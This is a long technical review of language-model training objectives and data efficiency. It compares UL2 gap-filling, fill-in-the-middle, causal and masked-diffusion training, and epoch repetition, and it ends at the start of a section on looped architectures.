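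Straight after pretraining, the causal decoder did best. It averaged 44.2% on about 30 tests without worked examples, compared with 43.5% for the two-way decoder and 39.9% for the encoder-decoder. Guessing would give 32.9%. All three had been trained to continue text. The team left out the span-corruption models because they can't respond usefully to a prompt without further training.

The team then fine-tuned every model on 13 billion tokens of tasks written as prompts, and the ranking reversed. The encoder-decoder trained on span corruption now did best on both sets of tests, with the two-way decoder trained on span corruption close behind on one of them. This result depended on both the architecture and the objective, since a causal decoder trained on span corruption and an encoder-decoder trained on prefix language modelling both did significantly worse than most of the other models.

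This is a strong result for gap-filling because all the models processed the same number of tokens, but those trained on span corruption predicted only 18% of them. Models trained on prefix language modelling predicted about half, and the causal models predicted every token.

Wang and colleagues also ran something close to the control that Google left out of its U-PaLM study. They took the causal decoder after 168 billion tokens and trained it on 51 billion more, either with the same causal objective or with span corruption and two-way reading. After identical fine-tuning, the span-corruption version was clearly better. A third version, which stayed causal in pretraining and switched to two-way reading only for fine-tuning, gained nothing. So neither the extra training nor a switch to two-way reading at fine-tuning can explain the improvement.

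This experiment didn't measure prompting, so it supports U-PaLM's gains after fine-tuning more than its gains from prompting. The second stage was also far longer than Google's, at 30% of the original training compared with about 0.1%.

### Is fill-in-the-middle free?

OpenAI tested a simpler way to combine the two kinds of training. In *fill-in-the-middle* training, software cuts some documents at two random points and moves the middle piece to the end, with markers to show where each piece begins. The earlier example sentence might become:

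(start) The keeper of the old lighthouse (end) until the winter of 1911 (middle) on the northern cape wrote down every passing ship

An ordinary causal model then trains on the rearranged text from left to right. It processes the text on both sides of the gap before it reaches the middle piece, so it learns to fill gaps without any change to its architecture.

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of either ordinary text or code. They compared models trained with half of the documents rearranged to models trained with none rearranged. At every size, the two versions had about the same loss on text in its normal order, and their scores on standard benchmarks matched within the margin of error. In another test on 50 billion tokens,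 rearranging up to 90% of documents did not visibly worsen ordinary prediction, but rearranging all of them did.

The likely reason is that the model still predicts every token. Moving the middle piece in effect turns one document into three shorter ones, and all three count towards the loss. Bavarian and colleagues mention unpublished preliminary experiments suggesting that this is crucial. UL2's loss, by contrast, covers only the removed spans.

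Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model a new skill with almost no change in ordinary next-token loss. Its compute-equivalent gain by that measure is about 1, so a developer couldn't use it to replace parameters or save compute on ordinary tasks.

Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues at Salesforce later tried to reproduce the result in *CodeGen2* (2023) and found a small drop in performance. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on code and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Fill-in-the-middle training lowered the share of problems solved by about one percentage point, or between one and two problems. They cite another team that also found a consistent drop.

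Adding gap-filling after pretraining takes much more extra compute than including it from the start. Bavarian and colleagues took a model trained on 100 billion tokens of normal text and tried 16 ways of then training it to fill gaps. Only one matched a model trained on gap-filling from the start, and it used 50 billion extra tokens, with 90% of documents rearranged and the full pretraining learning rate. Shorter training did give the models some ability to fill gaps, which fits with U-PaLM learning the skill from only 1.3 billion tokens. But nobody compared U-PaLM with a PaLM trained on gap-filling from the start, so U-PaLM may have learned the skill less well than such a model would.

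The experiments also give another reason not to rely on loss alone. Cutting up documents after packing them into training sequences, instead of before, lowered the gap-filling loss by only about 0.001 nats per token but clearly raised the share of gaps that models filled with working code.

### UL2's mixture on code

Nijkamp and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter decoder with UL2's mixture of objectives, mode tokens and two-way attention over the prompt. It scored nine points lower on HumanEval than a causal baseline. The other 1-billion-parameter models in the paper solve only about 7% to 10% of the problems, so unless the baseline was unusually strong, the UL2 model solved almost none.

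Nijkamp and colleagues blamed the small amount of practice at continuing text. In the original mixture, one example in seven was sequential and the model predicted a quarter of the text in each, so plain continuation covered only 3.6% of the text. They raised the share of sequential examples to half and had the model predict half of the text in each, which increased that coverage to 25%. HumanEval scores consistently improved.

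Their final recipe dropped most of UL2's details. Half of the examples used causal language modelling on intact text, and half used span corruption with randomly chosen gap lengths. The recipe also left out the mode tokens, because they made no notable difference. Other developers, including Google in its second stage of training for PaLM, also used mixtures with much more text continuation than the UL2 paper recommended. The code models in *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (2023), for example, trained on 60% causal language modelling, 20% prefix language modelling and 20% span corruption.

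Two-way reading had mixed results on code. Nijkamp and colleagues trained two decoders with the same mixed objective, one causal and one that read the first part of each sequence in both directions. The two-way model scored higher after fine-tuning on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions (80.6% against 77.4%) but slightly lower on HumanEval (6.7% against 8.0%), and it was no better at summarising articles from an example. In an earlier experiment on Python alone, two-way reading had not lowered HumanEval scores after the first 100,000 steps.

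### A team that switched back

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer but less controlled run, on a family of open mixture-of-experts decoders. The team first compared objectives on a model with 650 million parameters. It answered 1.4% of TriviaQA's questions correctly when trained with a UL2-style mixture, and none when trained with prefix language modelling alone. Xue and colleagues counted this in UL2's favour, but both scores were close to zero, and the comparison had no causal language modelling baseline.

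They then used the mixture to train a model with 8 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active per token. It learned quickly at first, but its accuracy at predicting the missing tokens had almost stopped improving by 780 billion tokens. The team switched to causal language modelling for the rest of the run, which passed 1 trillion tokens. For a 34-billion-parameter model with 6 billion active parameters, they used the mixture for only the first 50 billion of 200 billion tokens.

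Xue and colleagues suspect that gap-filling became too easy to teach the model much more. That is plausible for short gaps, where the surrounding words reveal much of the answer. But they did not train a causal model in parallel, so the slowdown might have happened with either objective. They also cut the share of code from about half to 15% at the switch, so progress before and after is hard to compare. Their report is useful as practical experience, but it is weak evidence that UL2 stops working in long runs.

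### PaLM 2 changed too much at once

Google's PaLM 2, released in 2023, is the most prominent model trained on a mixture of objectives. Yi Tay, who led the UL2 work, writes in *What happened to BERT & T5?* (2024) that it is probably the largest publicly disclosed model of this kind. PaLM 2 outperformed PaLM with fewer parameters, which could be read as confirming UL2's gains at full scale.

PaLM 2 can't confirm the gains from mixed objectives, because the objective was only one of several changes. Google attributes the model's improvement to a better split between model size and data, a more varied and multilingual dataset, and a new architecture and training on several tasks. TechCrunch reported at the launch that Google had given few technical details and no parameter counts.

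Leaked figures allow a rough estimate of how much the other changes mattered. CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 has 340 billion parameters, against PaLM's 540 billion. The same outlet put its training text at 3.6 trillion tokens, according to Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*, against PaLM's 780 billion. That gives a training compute of

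6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (3.6 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or 2.9 times PaLM's. PaLM 2 also spent it better, with about 11 tokens per parameter instead of 1.4. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla law, the new size and token count alone would lower the loss by 0.033 nats. At the optimal split, an improvement of that size takes about five times the compute.

A twofold gain from the objective would be hard to separate from a fivefold gain from scale, especially since the dataset was also new. To measure it, Google would have needed to train a second PaLM 2 that differed only in its objective.

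### UL2 against prefix language modelling in 2025

Google came back to the question with its open Gemma 2 models, which are causal decoders. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, copied the parameters of these decoders into both halves of an encoder-decoder and then trained the result on up to 2 trillion tokens. Google released models of this kind as T5Gemma. The team trained one version of each model with UL2 and another with prefix language modelling:

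| Encoder and decoder | Prompted tests: prefix | Prompted tests: UL2 | Instruction-tuned: prefix | Instruction-tuned: UL2 | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned: prefix | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned: UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B + 0.8B | 39.5 | 38.5 | 30.7 | 29.2 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| 2B + 2B | 49.7 | 50.1 | 46.4 | 42.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| 9B + 2B | 55.0 | 52.9 | 49.3 | 45.7 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| 9B + 9B | 63.1 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 61.5 | 91.4 | 91.8 |

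The prompted and instruction-tuned averages cover different tests, so scores are comparable only within each pair of columns. UL2 matched or slightly beat prefix language modelling on SuperGLUE, where the team fine-tuned each model to classify text. Prefix language modelling scored up to four points higher after instruction tuning. Neither objective was consistently better on the prompted tests.

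The two versions differed in more than their objective. The prefix models learned by *distillation*, training to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. The UL2 models learned only from the actual tokens, because the team found it hard to convert the larger model's predictions to UL2's format. Distillation often helps small models considerably, so the comparison favours prefix language modelling. UL2's narrow leads on prompted tests at 2B + 2B and 9B + 9B may therefore understate the benefit of its objective.

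Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues also tried changing objectives for the last 10% of training. Switching from prefix language modelling to UL2, which is fairly close to what Google did with PaLM, generally lowered the scores. This is evidence against a general benefit from ending with UL2, although the switch also meant giving up distillation. Switching from UL2 to prefix language modelling improved instruction-tuned scores and lowered the other two averages.

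The evidence on two-way reading is clearer. When the team restricted the encoder of the 2B + 2B model to reading left to right, its prompted average fell from 49.7 to 45.6 and its instruction-tuned average from 46.4 to 41.7. Both versions used prefix language modelling, so two-way reading can help a lot even without gap-filling. Extra training alone helped less. Another 6 trillion tokens raised the original Gemma 2 2B's prompted average from 47.9 to 48.6, still below the encoder-decoder's 49.7.

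### Encoder-decoders trained from scratch

A second Google study, *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), avoids the complications of starting from a finished decoder by training both architectures from scratch. It compares them at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, with every model trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens of the same text. The decoders used causal language modelling and the encoder-decoders used prefix language modelling, so the study tests the architecture and text continuation but not UL2's gap-filling.

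Encoder-decoders and causal decoders had similar scaling exponents. At equal size, the causal decoders had lower loss but took about twice the compute to train. At equal compute, their losses were nearly the same, with encoder-decoders slightly better at small amounts of compute and causal decoders slightly better at larger ones.

Before instruction tuning, the encoder-decoders were far worse than the decoders at working from prompts, even when their loss was about equal, as with the 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder and the 4-billion-parameter decoder. After instruction tuning on more than 1,800 tasks, the encoder-decoders caught up with decoders of the same size and took less compute to run.

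Zhang, Cheng and colleagues then let the causal decoders read their input in both directions during instruction tuning. The decoders improved substantially and overtook the encoder-decoders on tests without examples. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had found no benefit from almost the same change. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tuned their models for 190,000 steps instead of 10,000, which may have given the models time to adapt to two-way reading, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the different results.

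If the 2025 result holds, a developer can pretrain a causal model as usual and add two-way reading afterwards. Using UL2 from the start of training would then be less valuable, at least to the extent that its gains come from two-way reading.

### Why did causal modelling stay dominant?

By 2024, Tay no longer recommended gap-filling as a model's main training objective. In the retrospective, Tay calls it insufficient on its own because models predict too few of the tokens they process and the format is unnatural. Tay considers it best used as a supporting objective alongside causal language modelling.

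The first has the most experimental support. CodeGen2's UL2 model improved when it predicted more ordinary text, and fill-in-the-middle training, which keeps every token in the loss, did little or no harm. In the 2025 comparison of models trained from scratch, the encoder-decoders predicted only 0.8 trillion tokens, while the causal decoders predicted 1.6 trillion. But predicting fewer tokens doesn't always hurt performance much. Wang's two-way decoder in 2022 predicted half as many tokens as the causal one and scored only 0.7 points lower. The small decoder in the original UL2 experiments also had about the same loss as its causal counterpart.

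The student project on Llama 2 ran into the second problem. In an early version, Wang trained the model on inputs of the same length, each with about 186 gaps. The trained model then ignored the gaps in a short prompt unless the prompt included roughly 180 more. Varying the input length fixed this, so it was a flaw in the setup rather than a limit of the method. Still, causal training doesn't require a developer to choose the number and length of gaps.

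Serving cost is a reasonable explanation, but it has less evidence behind it. In a causal model, the intermediate results for each token don't depend on later tokens, so a server can store and reuse them as the conversation grows. If the model reads the whole conversation in both directions, each new message can change the results for all earlier messages, and the server has to compute them again. Tay considers this an intrinsic drawback of two-way decoders but thinks developers could work around it.

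The measurements in the two 2025 studies don't show that encoder-decoders are generally slower. Encoder-decoders trained from scratch processed more examples per second than decoders of the same size. The 9B + 9B Gemma model answered school mathematics questions better than Gemma 2 9B and took about as long. However, neither test covered long conversations with many turns, where reusing stored results matters most.

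The evidence mostly contradicts a third explanation, that instruction tuning gives causal models the same gains and so makes a different pretraining objective unnecessary. In 2022, gap-filling models were ahead of causal models after fine-tuning, and in 2025 encoder-decoders caught up with causal models after fine-tuning. The exception is two-way reading, which causal models seem able to learn with enough instruction tuning.

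Causal language modelling may also have looked better than it was because developers compared models straight after pretraining, before instruction tuning. Predicting the next token is very close to answering a prompt, so a causal model does well on prompted tests at that stage. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suspect that this match explains most of its early lead. Scores from that stage are a poor guide to choosing between objectives. Across all the Gemma experiments, pretraining and instruction-tuned scores had a rank correlation of 0.97, but mainly because larger models did better on both. Among models of the same size, the average correlation was only 0.42.

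Two-way reading may help less as models grow. Tay believes that it helps a lot in small models and is generally optional in large ones, but acknowledges that the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In line with this view, the gain from converting Gemma's decoder to an encoder-decoder, measured after instruction tuning with human feedback, was 7.1 points at 2B and 4.9 at 9B. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and 9B is far below the size of PaLM 2.

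## When data is scarce, can extra compute replace it?

Extra compute can replace some missing text. Repeating the same text up to about four times works nearly as well as training on fresh text. In small experiments, methods that stop a model from memorising its training text made extra compute worth two to four times as much data. Mixing training objectives also helps when text is repeated dozens of times, though it does little for causal models on fresh text. But these experiments repeated text far more heavily, relative to model size, than a large developer would need to.

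The question matters because compute is growing faster than text. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%.

### What a repeated token is worth

One pass through the training text is an *epoch*. With U unique tokens and R epochs, a model trains on D = R × U tokens. The second epoch takes as much compute as the first, but the model has already seen everything in it. If training goes on long enough, a causal model overfits, meaning it memorises the text and its loss on new text rises.

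The standard measurements come from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, first released in 2023. They trained more than 400 causal models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had only 0.5% higher loss than one that trained once on 178 billion. Returns then fell quickly, and by about 40 epochs further repetition was worthless. To describe this, the team replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an *effective* number of tokens:

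D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*)), with R\* ≈ 15

For the first few epochs, D′ is close to R × U, so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. But D′ never exceeds 16 × U, no matter how long training lasts.

That ceiling further limits how far longer training can replace model size. Under the re-fitted law, a model half Chinchilla's size needs 2.6 times as much fresh text to match it. If Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were all the text in existence, the half-size model would need 2.7 epochs instead. A model a third of the size would need 8.3 epochs and 2.8 times Chinchilla's training compute, and a quarter-size model couldn't match Chinchilla in any number of epochs. These figures are rough because they combine constants from two different datasets.

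Extra parameters also help less when text is limited, and in Muennighoff's fit their benefit shrinks faster than that of extra epochs. The team tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and a fixed compute budget. A model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, compared with 2.376 for a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs.

More recent measurements show less benefit from long repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters and compared each repeated run directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for those trained on 300. Muennighoff's formula gives a figure of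 about 25 epochs. It probably overestimates the value of repetition, because it can't describe runs in which repetition raises the loss, and the team left most such runs out of the fit.

Chai and Xiong found that the loss added by repetition, compared with fresh text at equal compute, follows

added loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1) × N/U

The damage from repeating data depends on the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. On a fixed set of text, repetition therefore harms larger models after fewer epochs. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

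With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, using more compute to add parameters or epochs would increase the loss. However, they used one training recipe throughout, and a better recipe can change the point at which extra compute stops helping.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the loss. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one even with its epochs and learning rate tuned.

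The main remedy was stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorisation harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With weight decay tuned for each size, larger models were always better, and their loss followed

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions

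An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43.

An *ensemble* did better still. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text with different random starting points and data orders, then averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each already beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
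| Best standard model | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many models with 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 |

The team estimates that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. The last three rows are extrapolations, but models the team trained came fairly close. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five such models did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much.

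If each of the five models trained for 16 epochs, as the team's rule for ensembles suggests, the ensemble used about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. The best standard model used about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP, so the ensemble used about 45 times as much compute for a gain equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text.

An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, but a small model can be trained to keep most of its gains. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. This *distilled* model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for an infinitely large model trained directly on the data. With the original data fixed, extra training compute therefore substituted for any increase in the final model's size, but this required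 training eight other models first.

The improvements carried over to question answering, where the best ensemble scored 9% higher than the best standard model on average across three tests. The preprint of the same work, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), also reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency over ordinary continued pretraining on mathematics text.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the improvement in data efficiency stayed roughly constant. Their fits suggest that it would continue at larger scale, but this is less certain because the largest public datasets hold thousands of times as much text.

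### How masked diffusion works

Another response to scarce text is to change the objective. *Masked-diffusion* models learn by restoring hidden tokens. For each passage, training works as follows:

1. Choose a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask with probability r.
3. Let the model read the remaining text in both directions and predict every hidden token.
4. Divide the loss by r, so that lightly masked passages still count.

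The model writes text by starting with a row of masks and filling them in over several steps. UL2's denoisers also hide part of the text, but they mostly use a few fixed settings and restore the missing spans from left to right.

A causal model faces the same prediction problems each time it sees a passage. Random masking can turn a passage of L tokens into 2^L different problems, so the model still gets new ones even in the hundredth epoch. This makes memorisation harder, but it also slows learning, because the model predicts only half of the tokens on average and has to learn to predict them from many different combinations of context.

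Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 100 masked-diffusion models with 100 causal (autoregressive) models in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. With 100 million unique tokens, the best causal model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. Using Muennighoff's formula, they estimated R\* at about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for causal models.

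The variety of prediction orders seems to explain at least part of this. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained causal models on the same text in 16 different token orders, their loss came close to that of diffusion models.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from a second group, found the same pattern in larger models. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and were trained for 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens. Larger causal models did worse than smaller ones, while larger diffusion models did better, and even the smallest diffusion model beat every causal model. In another experiment, a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens performed about as well as a causal model trained on 1.5 billion. Diffusion models eventually overfit, but much later than the causal models.

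### Were the causal models trained badly?

Both groups used settings developed for causal models trained on plentiful text, including the usual weight decay of 0.1. Kim and colleagues had found this value far too low for heavily repeated text, so the causal models may have done worse because they were under-regularised.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested this with 0.6-billion-parameter models trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens:

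| Training method | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| Causal, standard settings | 46.8 |
| Causal, with random tokens hidden from the input | 48.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Causal, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Causal, 10% dropout | 51.3 |

*Dropout* switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each training step, here in its feed-forward layers. Hiding input tokens gave a causal model nearly all the benefit of diffusion, and dropout or stronger weight decay gave more. Ni and colleagues, however, found that noise and dropout did not close the gap between causal models and diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues got no benefit from hiding input tokens or from dropout in the attention layers. Gao and colleagues also found that attention dropout helped little on tasks, so where a developer applies the noise seems to matter.

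*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more informative comparison by giving strong weight decay to both kinds of model, using 100 million unique tokens. At 257 million parameters, this lowered the causal model's loss from 3.88 to 3.42 and the diffusion model's from 3.60 to 3.48. Diffusion's large advantage disappeared, and the results were similarly close at 140 and 664 million parameters. The small remaining difference doesn't show which model is better, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss.

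Random masking still helped a little. Xu and colleagues added a second objective to causal training, predicting the next token from a partly masked input, and the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, although the second objective requires an extra forward pass for every batch. The gain grew from about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 in the largest models, as we would expect if masking mainly counters memorisation.

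Masking therefore appears to be one of several ways to regularise a model. On current evidence, a developer short of training text should first tune weight decay and dropout, and would then gain much less from switching to diffusion.

### What diffusion costs on fresh text

When text is plentiful, diffusion models need much more compute than causal models. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained causal models and three kinds of diffusion model at five compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. For each kind, they found the best model size at every budget and fitted a scaling law to the resulting losses.

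The scaling exponents were similar for all four, so the gaps in compute stayed roughly constant across the budgets. Masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute as causal training to reach the same loss, or 14 times with a less noisy version of its training loss. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 0.07. Duo, which replaces tokens with random other tokens instead of masks, needed 23 times as much compute as causal training. Eso-LM, a hybrid designed for faster text generation, needed 32 times as much.

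These factors may overstate the difference, because diffusion losses are upper bounds, but the causal model also did better on tasks. When Sahoo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, the causal model came first on all six standard tests. On the easier ARC science questions, it scored 72.7%, against 50.5% for masked diffusion. However, a lower loss didn't always mean a higher task score. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Duo scored 65.8%, the causal model 62.9% and masked diffusion 58.8%, although Duo had a worse loss than masked diffusion.

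The compute-optimal diffusion models had about half as many parameters as causal models with the same training budget. But they also had higher loss, so training a diffusion model is not a way to get the same performance from a smaller model.

### Training on both objectives

Causal training learns quickly and masked diffusion resists overfitting, so a model trained on both might get both benefits. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, tested this with the combined loss

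L = α × L(causal) + (1 − α) × L(masked diffusion)

α is the share of training that is causal, from 0 (pure masked diffusion) to 1 (purely causal). Both objectives update the same parameters in an ordinary transformer. In causal training, the model reads intact text from left to right. In diffusion training, it reads masked text in both directions, but each position still predicts the token after it, as in causal training. The team split 256 processors between the two objectives, so at α = 3/4, 192 of them did causal training. The finished model can run as an ordinary causal model without overhead.

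Samuel and Charpentier trained 50 models with 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens, counting repeats. They varied α and how many times the data was repeated, from one pass over 32 billion unique tokens to 128 passes over about 250 million. The table compares the best mixture with pure causal training when both models read from left to right. The scores are averages over nine tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

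| Repetitions | Best α | Mixed objectives | Causal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63/64 | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 19.1 | 9.4 |

When the data was repeated up to about 16 times, mixing brought little or no gain in causal evaluation. The 0.8-point lead with fresh text is probably noise. More than half of it comes from OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, and the table compares the best of several mixtures with a single causal setting.

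Purely causal models overfitted when the text was repeated about 32 times or more, but a suitable mixture of objectives prevented this. Samuel and Charpentier recommend choosing α, the causal share of training, so that the causal objective covers the text about 16 times. With 128 repetitions, that means α = 1/8. More than 32 causal repetitions led to overfitting, while fewer than 8 left the model undertrained.

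The 9.7-point lead at 128 repetitions overstates the practical benefit. The causal model learned fastest at first and then deteriorated, so a developer would have stopped its training much earlier. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) shows how much the stopping point can matter. Over 32 epochs on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, replacing some input tokens at random lowered the final loss of a 336-million-parameter model from 7.61 to 6.87. But the lowest loss during training hardly changed, at 4.89 without replacement and 4.83 with it.

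Samuel and Charpentier also used a weight decay of 0.1 in every run. Their causal baseline therefore has the same weakness as those in the early diffusion studies, and stronger weight decay might remove much of the gap. But Xu and colleagues got an improvement from adding masking to strong weight decay, which suggests that some of the gap would remain.

### What this means for UL2

UL2 combines two similar objectives. On fresh text, the dual-objective results are consistent with the later tests of gap-filling. Adding a little masked training taught the model a second skill without harming its causal performance. It didn't noticeably improve that performance, though, and the results show no sign of a twofold saving in compute.

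The results support the explanation that two-way reading produced part of U-PaLM's gains. When Samuel and Charpentier let their finished models read the prompt in both directions, without further training, scores rose by more than one point for most mixtures. Even with fresh text, models given only a small share of masked training also did much better in two-way evaluation than models trained on masked diffusion alone.

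The benefit under heavy repetition is a new finding, since the UL2 paper didn't examine that setting. It comes from the changing masks, not from predicting more tokens per example, which was the advantage Tay and colleagues saw in extreme denoising. Pure masked diffusion has the benefit even though it predicts fewer tokens than causal training.

A model trained with UL2's mixture can still overfit. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, a 2023 study of repeated pretraining data, a UL2-trained model that saw its text 256 times scored 74.5% on BoolQ after fine-tuning, compared with 78.8% for one trained on fresh text. On SQuAD, a reading test, repetition lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 82.3% to 79.3%. The paper doesn't report a causal model's scores alongside these, so these results don't show whether repetition hurt UL2 less than it would have hurt a causal model.

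### What would carry over to frontier models?

The safest result to apply at larger scale is that a few epochs do little harm. If Meta had trained Llama 3 70B for four epochs on its training text, which has about 200 tokens per parameter, z would have been about 0.015. Chai and Xiong's formula then gives an added loss of 0.0002 bits per byte, or less than 0.001 nats per token. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla law, four times as much fresh text would lower the model's loss by about 0.013 nats per token, so repeating text instead would reduce that benefit by only about a twentieth. The formula was fitted to models with at most 361 million parameters, far smaller than Llama 3 70B, but the predicted added loss is so small that even a large error would leave most of the benefit.

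In the more dramatic results, z was thousands of times higher than in the Llama example, at about 50 for Kim's 1.4-billion-parameter model and about 95 for Ni's smallest models. Very strong weight decay or a mostly masked objective might not help a model with as much text per parameter as the Llama example. Developers would move towards the higher values of z if they trained much larger models on the same text. With ten times the parameters, the same four epochs would add about twelve times as much loss.

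Diffusion would need an enormous amount of compute to overtake causal training on a frontier-sized dataset. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the compute required grows as U^2.174, where U is the number of unique tokens, so ten times the text requires about 150 times the compute. For 10 trillion unique tokens, their formula gives about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly 500,000 times the estimated training compute of PaLM 2.

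That figure is very uncertain, because the formula comes from datasets of 25 to 100 million tokens. For 10 billion tokens, the formula gives a threshold of about 10^24 FLOP, but Ni and colleagues saw a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model overtake a causal one on 10 billion tokens of Python code with about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. They compared coding scores at a fixed model size instead of the lowest loss at each compute budget, which may explain some of the difference. Even if the earlier figure were 100 times too high, the true threshold would be far above PaLM 2's compute. And if better-regularised causal models match diffusion, there may be no threshold.

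The right share of masked training probably depends on model size as well. In Chai and Xiong's runs with a fixed amount of text, larger models could train for far fewer epochs before overfitting. This contradicts earlier work that found overfitting doesn't depend on model size, which is part of the reason Samuel and Charpentier expect their advice on α to hold for larger models.

Repeated data may hurt sparse models more than dense ones. In Ni's experiments, a causal mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, did worse on repeated text than dense models with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) likewise finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data. An estimate based only on active parameters would then understate the damage from repetition.

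Frontier developers are more likely to run out of particular kinds of text than of text in general. At Apple, Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), using more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed a small supply of scarce text, such as German or mathematics, with abundant general text that the model saw only once. The best number of repetitions for the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20, several times the usual limit of about four, because the fresh text kept the model from overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss.

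Training on a larger, less strictly filtered dataset often worked better than repeating the best data. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web collection by quality (26 million tokens) with a larger set from the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the narrow set and 2.33 with the broader one.

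## Which architectures let computation grow without parameters, or the reverse?

Looped models and parallel streams add computation to a network while adding few or no parameters. Mixture-of-experts models add parameters while adding little or no computation. In an ordinary dense model, computation and parameters grow together because every token uses each parameter once. An encoder-decoder such as UL2 uses less computation for its size, since each token passes through only about half of the model's parameters.

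Extra computation can make up for missing parameters, but inefficiently. In most experiments so far, a model that reuses its parameters performs like a dense model with up to about twice as many, but uses more compute per token than that larger model would. Extra computation substitutes for parameters better in mathematics and code than in recalling facts.

### Running the same layers again

A *looped* model sends each token through some of its layers several times. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one with eight layers. The first two process the text, the middle four form a block that repeats, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. Each pass through the block combines the output of the previous pass with the original input. With 32 passes, the network runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

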